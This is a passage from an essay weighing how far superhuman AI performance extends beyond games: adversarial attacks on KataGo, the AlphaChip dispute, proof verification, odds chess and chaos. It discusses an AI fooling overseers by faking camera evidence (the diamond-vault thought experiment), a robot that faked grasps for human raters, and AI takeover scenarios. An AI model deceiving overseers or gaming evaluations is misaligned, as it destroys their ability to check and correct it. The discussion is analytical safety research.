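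The attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations a move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any person. KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games with ten million simulations a move, which would take a good home computer over an hour. Yet amateurs can beat the attacker, because it plays badly against anyone without KataGo's blind spot.

By the Elo formula, the attacker's 97.3 per cent score puts it about 620 points above KataGo. KataGo is far stronger than the best professionals, and they are far stronger than the amateurs who beat the attacker. No set of ratings can fit all these results, because ratings rank every player on a single scale.

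Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and learned to use its method without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. Others have since beaten several other leading programs in the same way. So people can understand this machine weakness well enough to use it, and beginners can easily learn to defend against it.

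### How well the repairs worked

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training games in December 2022. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training against the repaired program, it won 47 per cent of games.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair and two others. One was an arms race in which they trained KataGo and an attacker against each other in turn for nine rounds. The other was a new Go program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer, to find out whether KataGo's type of network was to blame. Ring attacks beat that program too. The table gives the results for the other two repairs:

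| Version of KataGo | Attack | KataGo's simulations a move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | New trick without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, with more such training | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | Ring, from a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
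| After nine rounds of the arms race | Ring, from the last attacker in the race | 65,536 | 42% |

Each repaired version defended well against the attacks it had trained against, and those that searched most were harder to beat. But the newly trained attacker in the table needed less than 5 per cent of the computing that had gone into the version it beat. To a person, the new rings differ only slightly from the old ones and are no harder to defend against. KataGo seems to have learned particular kinds of ring without learning the general idea. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to correct a mistake they all share.

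It is still fair to call KataGo superhuman, because the word describes its average result against opponents who play more or less normally. That average is a poor guide to its worst result against someone looking for a weakness. If a program wins 1,000 games in a row, a standard calculation gives 95 per cent confidence that it loses fewer than three games in 1,000, but the calculation applies only to opponents like those it has already played. People had used KataGo for three years before the attack, apparently without anyone exploiting the fault.

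A professional should still trust a strange move by KataGo in an ordinary game. When there is a large ring of stones on the board, counting the empty points next to it would be wiser than relying on the program's 99 per cent estimate of its chance of winning.

### Google's chip layouts

Experts still disagree about whether Google's AlphaChip, which arranges ready-made blocks such as memory on a digital chip, has achieved a superhuman result at all. In *Nature* in 2021, AlphaChip's creators said that it could produce a layout in under six hours that matched or beat human designers' layouts on every key measure. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* later described AlphaChip's layouts as superhuman.

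AlphaChip learns by placing the blocks one at a time and receiving a score at the end. The score is the estimated wire length plus half the estimated crowding of components and half the estimated crowding of wires. The chip's real speed and power use become clear only after other software has placed the small components and drawn every wire.

In *The False Dawn*, Markov (2023) compared two separate evaluations of the method and concluded that it was worse than human designers, and both slower and worse than commercial software and an old technique called simulated annealing. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout and keeps the improvements. It sometimes accepts a worse layout, but less often as the run goes on.

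AlphaChip's creators replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the main outside evaluation had skipped the practice on earlier chips that lets AlphaChip learn from experience. They said it had also used a twentieth as many machines to collect training data and half as many graphics processors, and had stopped before training was complete. These objections were serious because a test of a learning program means little if the program hasn't been allowed to learn. They also said that a committee at Google had earlier declined to publish a paper by Markov and others because its data did not support its conclusions, so Markov was not neutral.

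Cheng, Kahng and colleagues then repeated their evaluation in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), whose latest version covers events up to November 2025. This time they started from the trained AlphaChip network that Google had released, used about ten times as many data collectors as before, and trained for twice as long as Google suggested. They tested each of three designs in three manufacturing technologies, for a total of nine cases.

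Simulated annealing got a better score than AlphaChip's released network in six of the nine cases and shorter final wiring in seven, although AlphaChip did better on one measure of timing in more than half. On the two larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip overall in five of six cases. The commercial program had the shortest wiring of all in eight of the nine. The results for one four-core processor show how large the gap could be:

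| Method | Final wire length | Power | Computing used (processor-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip | 33.2 m | 4.57 W | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 28.9 m | 4.51 W | 896 |
| Human expert | 25.9 m | 4.47 W | Not given |
| Commercial program | 23.1 m | 4.43 W | 2.6 |

This was one of AlphaChip's worse cases, and on another design its wiring was slightly shorter than simulated annealing's. But poor training no longer convincingly explains the overall result. On a test block that Google published, Cheng and colleagues got a slightly better score from AlphaChip than Google's reference run did, and simulated annealing still beat AlphaChip.

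They also found a problem with the score itself. They compared the scores of 30 good layouts of one design with measurements of the finished layouts. The better-scoring layout in a pair had shorter final wiring about 70 per cent of the time, but better timing only about half the time. AlphaChip could therefore keep improving its score without making the chip any faster.

Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in its AI processors, with ten in one generation and 15 in another, according to *That Chip Has Sailed*. This is good evidence that the layouts work, but not that they are better than those other methods would have produced for the same chips. As of November 2025, outsiders could not repeat the original comparison because Google had not made all its data and code public. The claim that AlphaChip's layouts are superhuman is therefore unproven on the public evidence.

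### Choosing a check

A match tests a program only against the opponents it meets, so the best way to strengthen the test is to add opponents that try to break the program. Wang and colleagues trained their second attacker with about 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo, and found a weakness that years of ordinary games had not revealed.

Building a device tests everything at once, including physical effects that nobody thought to simulate. But it tests them only under the conditions at the time, as Layzell found when the soldering iron was unplugged. A working device also doesn't show that another design would have been worse. To show that, someone has to build or simulate a good rival under the same conditions. The AlphaChip dispute was mostly about this kind of comparison.

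A second simulator can catch a design that exploits errors in the first, provided that the two don't share those errors. Running the Doom controller in the real game exposed its exploits in the same way. But a second simulator can also reject a design that works. When Bird and Layzell simulated one of the evolved oscillators with all the stray effects they expected, the simulated circuit didn't oscillate, although the real one did.

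A formal proof can cover every case, including those nobody has tried. To get one, people must state exactly what they want, which is much easier in mathematics than in chip design.

### Ten thousand agents and a vortex

In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that settled a famous open problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could, according to these equations, reach unlimited speed within a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered a million dollars for a solution.

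According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started work. They exchanged 2.7 million messages. The proof shows that a fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth outside force, can form a vortex that shrinks and stretches as it spins faster. Its speed grows without limit while its total energy stays finite.

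A second AI model took another 17 hours to translate the argument into Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, and verify it. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and earlier steps, regardless of how many agents worked on it or whether anyone finds it convincing. Anyone can repeat the check, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out, so nobody has to take OpenAI's word for it.

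Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported on the day of the announcement that mathematicians would need time to understand the significance of the new proofs, even those already verified. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had a similar experience recently, when he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used AI models to prove a related result about fluids without friction and verified it in Lean. Buckmaster called the first machine-written proof he received "the most horrendous I have ever read". He and Alpöge had planned to spend more time on a better write-up.

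This reverses the usual order in mathematics, where other experts accept a long proof only after following it. But mathematicians have a good place to start when they study the Navier–Stokes proof, because both teams relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had shown how to build a breakdown out of an infinite series of well-behaved layers. Krenn's group had no such starting point when it first looked at its stranger detector designs.

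People still have to check that the statement in Lean is the one they meant to prove. For example, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already produced breakdowns using forces that were not smooth enough to meet the prize conditions. If someone had left the smoothness condition out of the formal statement, Lean would have correctly accepted a proof of something much less important. The method is so useful because reading one statement carefully is far easier than following the whole argument.

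### The diamond in the vault

All these checks depend on people being able to recognise the result they want. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by the non-profit Alignment Research Center, describes a case where they can't.

Suppose an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery while its owners watch through a camera. The system predicts what the camera would show after a long series of actions, and searches for a series that ends with the diamond apparently safe. The plans it finds are too complicated for the owners to follow. One plan might stop a thief, while another might let the thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. Both plans get the same score because the video looks the same.

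Running the plan doesn't help the owners, because the screen would show the diamond whether or not it was still there. A second simulator that predicts only the video would give the same answer as the first. A formal proof would need a definition of "the diamond is still there" that covers every way of faking it. The owners can add cameras and alarms, but a search that considers enough plans may find one that fools those too.

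The system may have the missing information, however, because its network might have to track where the diamond really is to predict the video accurately. The Alignment Research Center asked how to train a second program, called a reporter, to answer questions using that information. The obvious way is to train it on cases where people already know the answer, but the reporter could do well on those either by using the network's information about the diamond or by predicting what a person would believe after watching the video. The two methods give different answers only when the video fools people, and the training cases can't include such videos because nobody can label them correctly.

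Researchers who look for concepts in chess networks have an easier task because they can check a probe's output against the board or a strong chess program. The physicists who ran the tokamak also had an advantage over the vault's owners, because they could see which coils the network was using.

The owners could open the vault and look. In most real situations somebody can make a similar check later, and it would catch many false successes. The goal of the thought experiment is a method that would work even in the worst case, where inspection is impossible or comes too late. It doesn't show how often such cases would arise.

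A much simpler version of this problem has already occurred. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which people watched short video clips of a simulated robot hand and chose the ones where it seemed closest to grasping an object. The robot learned to hold its hand in front of the object, where from the camera's angle it looked like a grasp even though the hand was touching nothing. The researchers had spotted the trick, so they knew which visual cues to add to make depth easier to judge, and this solved the problem.

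## Would the same advantage hold outside games and design problems?

Go players know all the rules of the game. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect machines to have a much larger advantage in the physical world, because nobody fully knows how it works. A more capable system could use what people have missed, and people might not recognise the result as a solution even if they saw it in advance.

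In *Strong uncontainability*, Yudkowsky gives two reasons to expect the same advantage outside games and design problems. The first is that some parts of the world are complicated and only partly explored, including human psychology, which people have often found surprising ways to exploit. The second is that people in the tenth century could not have worked out the limits of twentieth-century technology, even though they had the same kind of brain. Yudkowsky asks why ours should be the first generation to have found the real laws of the universe.

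He also lists reasons for doubt. Chemists know enough to be confident that no agent, however clever, could turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals. And if anyone could travel faster than light, it would be even harder to explain why we see no sign of other civilisations.

Physicists' equations already describe ordinary matter extremely well, so people today are better placed than the householder who knew nothing about compressing gases. But they mostly don't know what those equations imply for something as complicated as a living cell, which makes them more like the Go professionals. There is far more to discover about a cell than about a Go board, and some of it might look as strange to us as an air conditioner did to the householder. The argument therefore doesn't require new fundamental physics.

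### Room above evolution

*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the same advantage would hold in biology. Its first example is algae, which are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide that can double their numbers in less than a day. Like all cells, they contain ribosomes, which build proteins from genetic instructions. So tiny self-copying factories are possible, and a designer who understood ribosomes better might get them to build things that no organism makes.

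They then argue that evolution has missed many good designs. It is slow, has to start from accidental changes to an existing design, and has trouble with improvements that need several changes at once. A mutation that gives a 3 per cent reproductive advantage takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. (They give 2,763 generations for a population of a million, but the formula behind their first figure, 2 ln(*N*)/*s* for a population *N* and an advantage *s*, gives 921.) If five genes help only when they occur together, and each is found in a tenth of the population, one organism in 100,000 will have all five.

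One result is the nerve that controls a giraffe's larynx, which runs from the brain down the neck, around the main artery from the heart and back up to the throat, about fifteen feet in all. In fish, the same nerve took a straight path to the gills, and evolution never rerouted it as necks grew longer.

Evolution also favoured weak materials. The attractions that hold a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds between carbon atoms in diamond. This weakness helped evolution because a protein often still works after a small change, and may even work slightly better. A designer who could plan several changes ahead would have less need for materials that tolerate small changes.

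All this is good evidence that nature is far from the physical limits, but weaker evidence that people couldn't understand a design closer to those limits. Engineers understand steel well, for example, even though it is much stronger than bone.

In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that it's hard to predict the exact technology a superintelligence would design, but easier to predict that it would run close to the physical limits. This is much like expecting Deep Blue to win without knowing its moves. But a superintelligent engineer doesn't yet have past results that anyone can check, as a chess program does.

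Their example of a successful forecast is a 1959 lecture in which the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that all the books ever written would fit in a cube of material one two-hundredth of an inch wide. He could work out from physics roughly what was possible, but not how to do it or how long it would take. More than sixty years later, a two-terabyte memory card holds about a 57th of that much information and takes up more space.

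### Familiar ideas, used better

*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* uses chess to argue nearly the opposite. Experts can usually name the points for and against AlphaZero's moves, even if they can't say why it preferred one good move to another. The program found no secret way to win from the opening, and its main lessons for people were fairly small, such as pushing the rook's pawn a little more often.

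According to the essay, the same would be true of more general systems. A superintelligence would still need a source of energy, and no engine it built could beat the known limits on turning heat into work. If someone asked it how to make more paperclips, its advice would be better than a consultant's but still recognisable. It would probably recommend cheap metal, large factories and sensible shipping routes.

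Readers replied that Go looks different from chess, and that the trend across games matters more than chess alone. A machine has no room to surprise anyone at tic-tac-toe, some room in chess and more in Go. *Rich domain* extends this list to the human brain, then the internet, then the real world. If machine play gets stranger as the possibilities grow, chess will understate how strange it can get in these richer domains.

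The trend is less regular than that, however, and the size of a domain is a poor guide to whether people can follow the best solutions in it. Six-piece chess endings are a tiny part of chess, but their longest wins are harder to understand than almost anything in a full game. Poker has hidden information, which chess lacks, yet a few lines of arithmetic explain Libratus's enormous bets.

### Chess without a queen

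The same essay makes the testable prediction that a grandmaster rated 2500 should reliably beat AlphaZero if AlphaZero plays without its queen. It puts AlphaZero's rating at about 3500 and the value of a pawn at about 200 rating points, so without its queen AlphaZero should play at only about 1500.

Chess players call this kind of handicap "odds". Volunteers have trained versions of Leela specially for odds games, and these versions have played over a million games against people. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes an early match with the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast players, later played three versions. The results against Joel Benjamin, Fabiano Caruana and the one-minute players come from an online discussion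 between Kaufman and Blass, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). The remaining results in the table are from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

| Leela plays without | Time for each player | Opponent | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Caruana, then ranked second in the world | 8½–½ |
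| A knight | Blitz | Nakamura | 14–2 |
| A knight | 15 minutes + 10 seconds a move | Lenderman | 15–3 |
| A knight | Classical (slow) | Benjamin, a grandmaster | 3½–4½ |
| A rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Nakamura | 9½–4½ |
| A rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | Players with an average rating of 2166 | 22–9 |
| Its queen (opponent lacks a knight) | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster | 14–20 |
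| Its queen | 1 minute | Players rated over 3000 at one-minute chess on Lichess | 363–83 |

The prediction was badly wrong for fast chess. In blitz, a person needs to be nearly as strong as an International Master, the title below grandmaster, to break even against Leela without its queen. That suggests a playing strength near 2400 instead of 1500.

Material counts for more when people have time to think. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that, at classical speed, an evenly matched opponent would be rated about 2600 if Leela gave up a knight and 2400 if it gave up a rook. The essay's arithmetic, which uses the usual values of three pawns for a knight and five for a rook, gives 2900 and 2500. Compared with the project's estimates, these figures are about 300 points too high for the knight but only about 100 too high for the rook.

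Thinking time makes a very large difference. Playing without a rook, Leela performed at a rating of 2909 in blitz against grandmasters from the world's top 50, but at only 2321 in the classical games. Leela still moved at blitz speed in the classical games, so almost all the extra time went to the people. The comparison is rough because different people played in each set of games, but much of Leela's success at odds clearly depends on its opponents having little time to think.

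It also depends on their mistakes. A perfect player who started with an extra rook would almost certainly win every time. In the Jerusalem games, everyone who beat Leela had a Lichess accuracy score of at least 97 per cent, while some people lost with scores of 90 to 92 per cent. They usually lost by overlooking something in a complicated position. The people who won simplified the game.

Leela therefore plays to keep the game complicated. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that in odds games, creating and maintaining tension matters much more than playing the best moves, and that Leela may have to give up even more pawns to do it. Leela also avoids even trades because, as Kaufman points out, against any opponent it is better to be behind 9 to 8 than 5 to 4.

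People can get better at beating Leela. In 2026, the project offered $300 to the first titled player to win a 30-game series in which Leela started without its queen and the opponent started without a knight. Xiong was the only one to finish ahead, and he said that playing many one-minute games against the version without a queen had helped. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so even one extra second per move helped a lot.

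Leaving out the king, a starting army is worth 39 points, of which a rook is worth 5 and a queen 9. A large advantage in skill can therefore make up for about an eighth of the army against a strong master with plenty of time, and nearly a quarter in a quick game. Skill can make up for much more material than many players expected, but only a limited amount.

Arbital suggests that the limit could be far higher outside games. A sufficiently powerful AI might take over the stock market in a month starting from $1,000, or defeat all the world's armed forces with a protein synthesiser and a 72-hour head start. Odds chess cannot test this, because Leela can only use the moves that chess allows, while Arbital describes a system that finds new kinds of move.

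### Positions that nobody could win

The writer Erik Hoel imagines a much larger handicap in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, in which a superintelligence plays chess with only its king and pawns. He expects that even he, a casual player, would beat it easily. It would have 8 of the 39 points of material, far less than Leela had in any of these matches. Hoel also thinks great human players would consistently beat a superintelligence that started a game of StarCraft 30 seconds late.

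He argues more broadly that many problems have no clever shortcut, so people who fail to find one aren't necessarily too stupid to see it. He compares a lone AI trying to conquer the world to a StarCraft player who starts with one worker on a map already full of enemy bases.

Hoel is right that some positions are lost no matter who plays them. In chess, the rules define every legal move, so a computer can sometimes prove that they all lose. Nobody can list every possible action in the physical world. Someone in the eleventh century might have concluded, after careful thought, that a house could not be cooled below the temperature of the nearest river, because they did not know about refrigeration.

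The comparison also assumes that the starting position is fixed. One of Hoel's readers replied that people might gradually hand over decisions to AI because its advice was so good. A system that gained control this way would not have to overcome the handicap.

Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* adds that a person can avoid a humiliating loss to a chess program by running a second copy of it and playing that copy's moves. People could likewise ask one AI to help them against another. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Kraus (2025) says they reply that people would not know how to keep the other systems on their side. If people couldn't understand the second system's advice, they would also have to decide whether to trust it.

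Hoel doubts that one system could be better at everything, because he thinks getting better at some tasks makes it harder to do others. Yudkowsky mocks a similar idea in *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*. A small-town player, Mr Humman, believes his favourite opening makes him the equal of anyone in the "top tier", and even proposes to cover a visiting master's weaknesses. The master is better than him at every part of chess. That doesn't guarantee he is better at everything else, and he tells Humman that the possibilities of chess "are not as wide as the Earth" and that Humman surely knows many things he does not.

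### Twelve bounces

In some systems, a tiny error grows so quickly that nobody can predict their behavior for long. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, calculates how quickly this happens in a simplified game of pinball. Three round discs stand in a triangle, and the player tries to keep a ball bouncing between them. There is no friction, and the ball bounces perfectly.

Suppose the ball's path is off by a small distance *e*. It strikes the curved disc at a slightly different point, where the surface has turned by an angle of at least *e*/*R*, with *R* the disc's radius. The bounce doubles this difference in angle. By the time the ball crosses the gap *L* to the next disc, the error has grown to at least

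2*L* × *e*/*R*

With discs 2 centimetres in radius and gaps of 5 centimetres, each bounce multiplies the error by five. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, so a ball that should have hit the middle of a disc could miss it. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from measuring the starting position much more precisely without making the speed less certain.

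Better instruments help surprisingly little. If someone knows the ball's position to within a thousandth of a millimetre, the error grows to the radius of a disc after about six bounces. Measuring the position ten thousand times more precisely adds only about six bounces. Greater intelligence cannot remove this limit, because the rules are already known and the calculation is easy.

Weather forecasting has a similar limit. Heninger and Johnson (2023) report in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that forecasts remain better than historical averages for about ten days, so Hoel slightly overstates the problem when asking how a superintelligence could conquer the world if it couldn't even predict next week's weather. They think chaos probably makes some human behaviour unpredictable too, which would make people harder to manipulate. But they say nobody knows how much the chaos in single neurons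 affects the whole brain.

An unpredictable system can still be useful to someone who doesn't need to predict it in detail. Heninger and Johnson point out that the overall statistics of a chaotic system are sometimes predictable. AI Impacts also explains that the best pinball players avoid the chaotic part of the table by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming it at ramps that bring it back.

Another answer is to keep correcting the ball's path. If a machine could measure the path to within a tenth of a millimetre and nudge the ball after every bounce, the error would grow to about half a millimetre and then shrink again, so the ball could stay between the discs indefinitely. The tokamak controller and the racing drones work roughly this way.

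However, the machine has to be able to act on the system the whole time. Chaos is therefore a strong objection to a plan made in advance and then left to run, such as a single message meant to start a long chain of events, but a much weaker objection to a machine that already controls a factory or a power grid.

### Move 37 or the endgame table

A machine might make a useful discovery that people have missed the way AlphaGo found Move 37, with trained judgement and a fairly short search. Or the discovery might take an exhaustive search, as the 262-move chess win did. Only the first case suggests that a more intelligent machine would have a large advantage elsewhere, because exhaustive search needs a great deal of computing and very little judgement. Exhaustive search also wouldn't work for molecules, because there are far too many possible ones to check.

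A search may find a good answer in a reasonable time even when finding the perfect one would take impossibly long. For example, no known method can quickly find the shortest route through every large set of towns, but delivery companies use routes that are nearly as short.

Some physical problems reward judgement. The Chalmers network, for example, needed only a tiny fraction of the possible filter layouts. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that a slightly altered protein often does nearly the same job. If this is right, proteins have a similar advantage, because a program can learn from one design which others are worth trying.

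Useful structures may be harder to find among the stronger materials that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. By their own account, changing one component of a tightly bonded structure is less likely to produce another useful structure. They would expect an intelligent designer to reach designs that such small changes wouldn't by reasoning, as human engineers do. But human engineers also build many prototypes, so we can't tell from their record how far reasoning would get without them.

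### A simulator for everything else

In nearly all the successes so far, someone could state the goal exactly, test candidates easily and mostly trust the results. Sokota and colleagues, who built the Stratego program Ataraxos, conclude that methods like theirs are now practical for many strategic problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". Their simulator updates the game state millions of times a second.

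The same paper begins by naming financial markets, military conflict and negotiations as places where people hide information from each other. Nobody has a simulator for any of these that is anywhere near as accurate as one for Stratego. A program could practise in an inaccurate simulator, but it might learn to win only there, as the Doom controller did.

General-purpose models have relaxed part of this condition, since a laboratory no longer needs to build a special program for every problem. The models still benefit from a reliable way to check their answers. Lean verified the Navier–Stokes proof, and laboratory tests showed which of OpenAI's proteins bound their targets. Neither result shows how well the models would do at tasks where success is hard to define or takes years to measure.

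In a newsletter on AI research, Clark describes a test that comes closer to ordinary science. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory ask an AI agent to measure a material's thermal properties by heating it. The agent designs its own experiments and has a simulator to help interpret them, but the simulator may be too coarse or use incorrect physics. For each property, the agent must give a range that it is 95 per cent sure contains the true value. To do well, it has to notice when the simulator is wrong, which a chess program never has to do.

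### Waiting for the experiment

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a superintelligence would need some experiments, but they don't expect these to slow it down much. They write that it could think at least 10,000 times faster than people. In the book, their "best wild guess" is that it would need less than a week to learn to design genomes for new forms of life.

Understanding AI finds this hard to reconcile with the book's opening chapters, where Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can reliably control what an AI becomes because engineers grow it through training rather than designing it piece by piece. They say the same of evolution, and add that nobody, however clever, could have predicted the peacock's tail. If grown things are unpredictable in general, a superintelligence should have trouble predicting what a redesigned organism will do.

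One reply is that designing something can be easier than predicting what nature has produced. Arbital suggests that a protein designer could choose sequences that fold strongly and predictably. A bridge engineer does much the same by choosing a shape whose strength is easy to calculate. But a designed protein still has to work inside a cell that nobody designed, so choosing a predictable one removes only part of the difficulty.

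Faster thinking doesn't shorten the wait for experiments. Suppose a project takes people ten years, half of it spent thinking and half waiting for experiments. A machine that thinks 10,000 times faster finishes the thinking in about four and a half hours, but the experiments still take five years. To finish in a week, it would have to cut the experimental time by a factor of about 260.

According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares think an advanced AI could do this by running advanced simulations, getting more information out of existing data, designing things with enough margin to work despite remaining uncertainty, and using its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that the combined savings could be very large, but doubts that they would make microscopic self-copying factories easy to invent, especially for a system only moderately smarter than people.

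Simulation is the most important of these. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* notes that an experienced engineer can often get a complex circuit board to work first time because the chips on it are extremely predictable, but that no such stock of well-understood parts exists for tiny molecular machines. According to the essay, a machine could in principle simulate everything from known physics, but exact calculations become impossibly long for anything much larger than a small molecule, and approximations can be wrong about which design works.

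Safety margins help when the designer knows what might go wrong. An engineer unsure about the load on a bridge can use thicker steel, but a protein designer has no obvious way to add a margin against an unexpected immune reaction.

Faster laboratories would speed up some experiments a great deal. A robot can test thousands of proteins at once, and better instruments can give the results sooner. Other experiments take a fixed amount of time, however quickly anyone thinks. If no early sign reliably predicts whether a treatment causes harm after ten years, a researcher has to wait ten years to find out.
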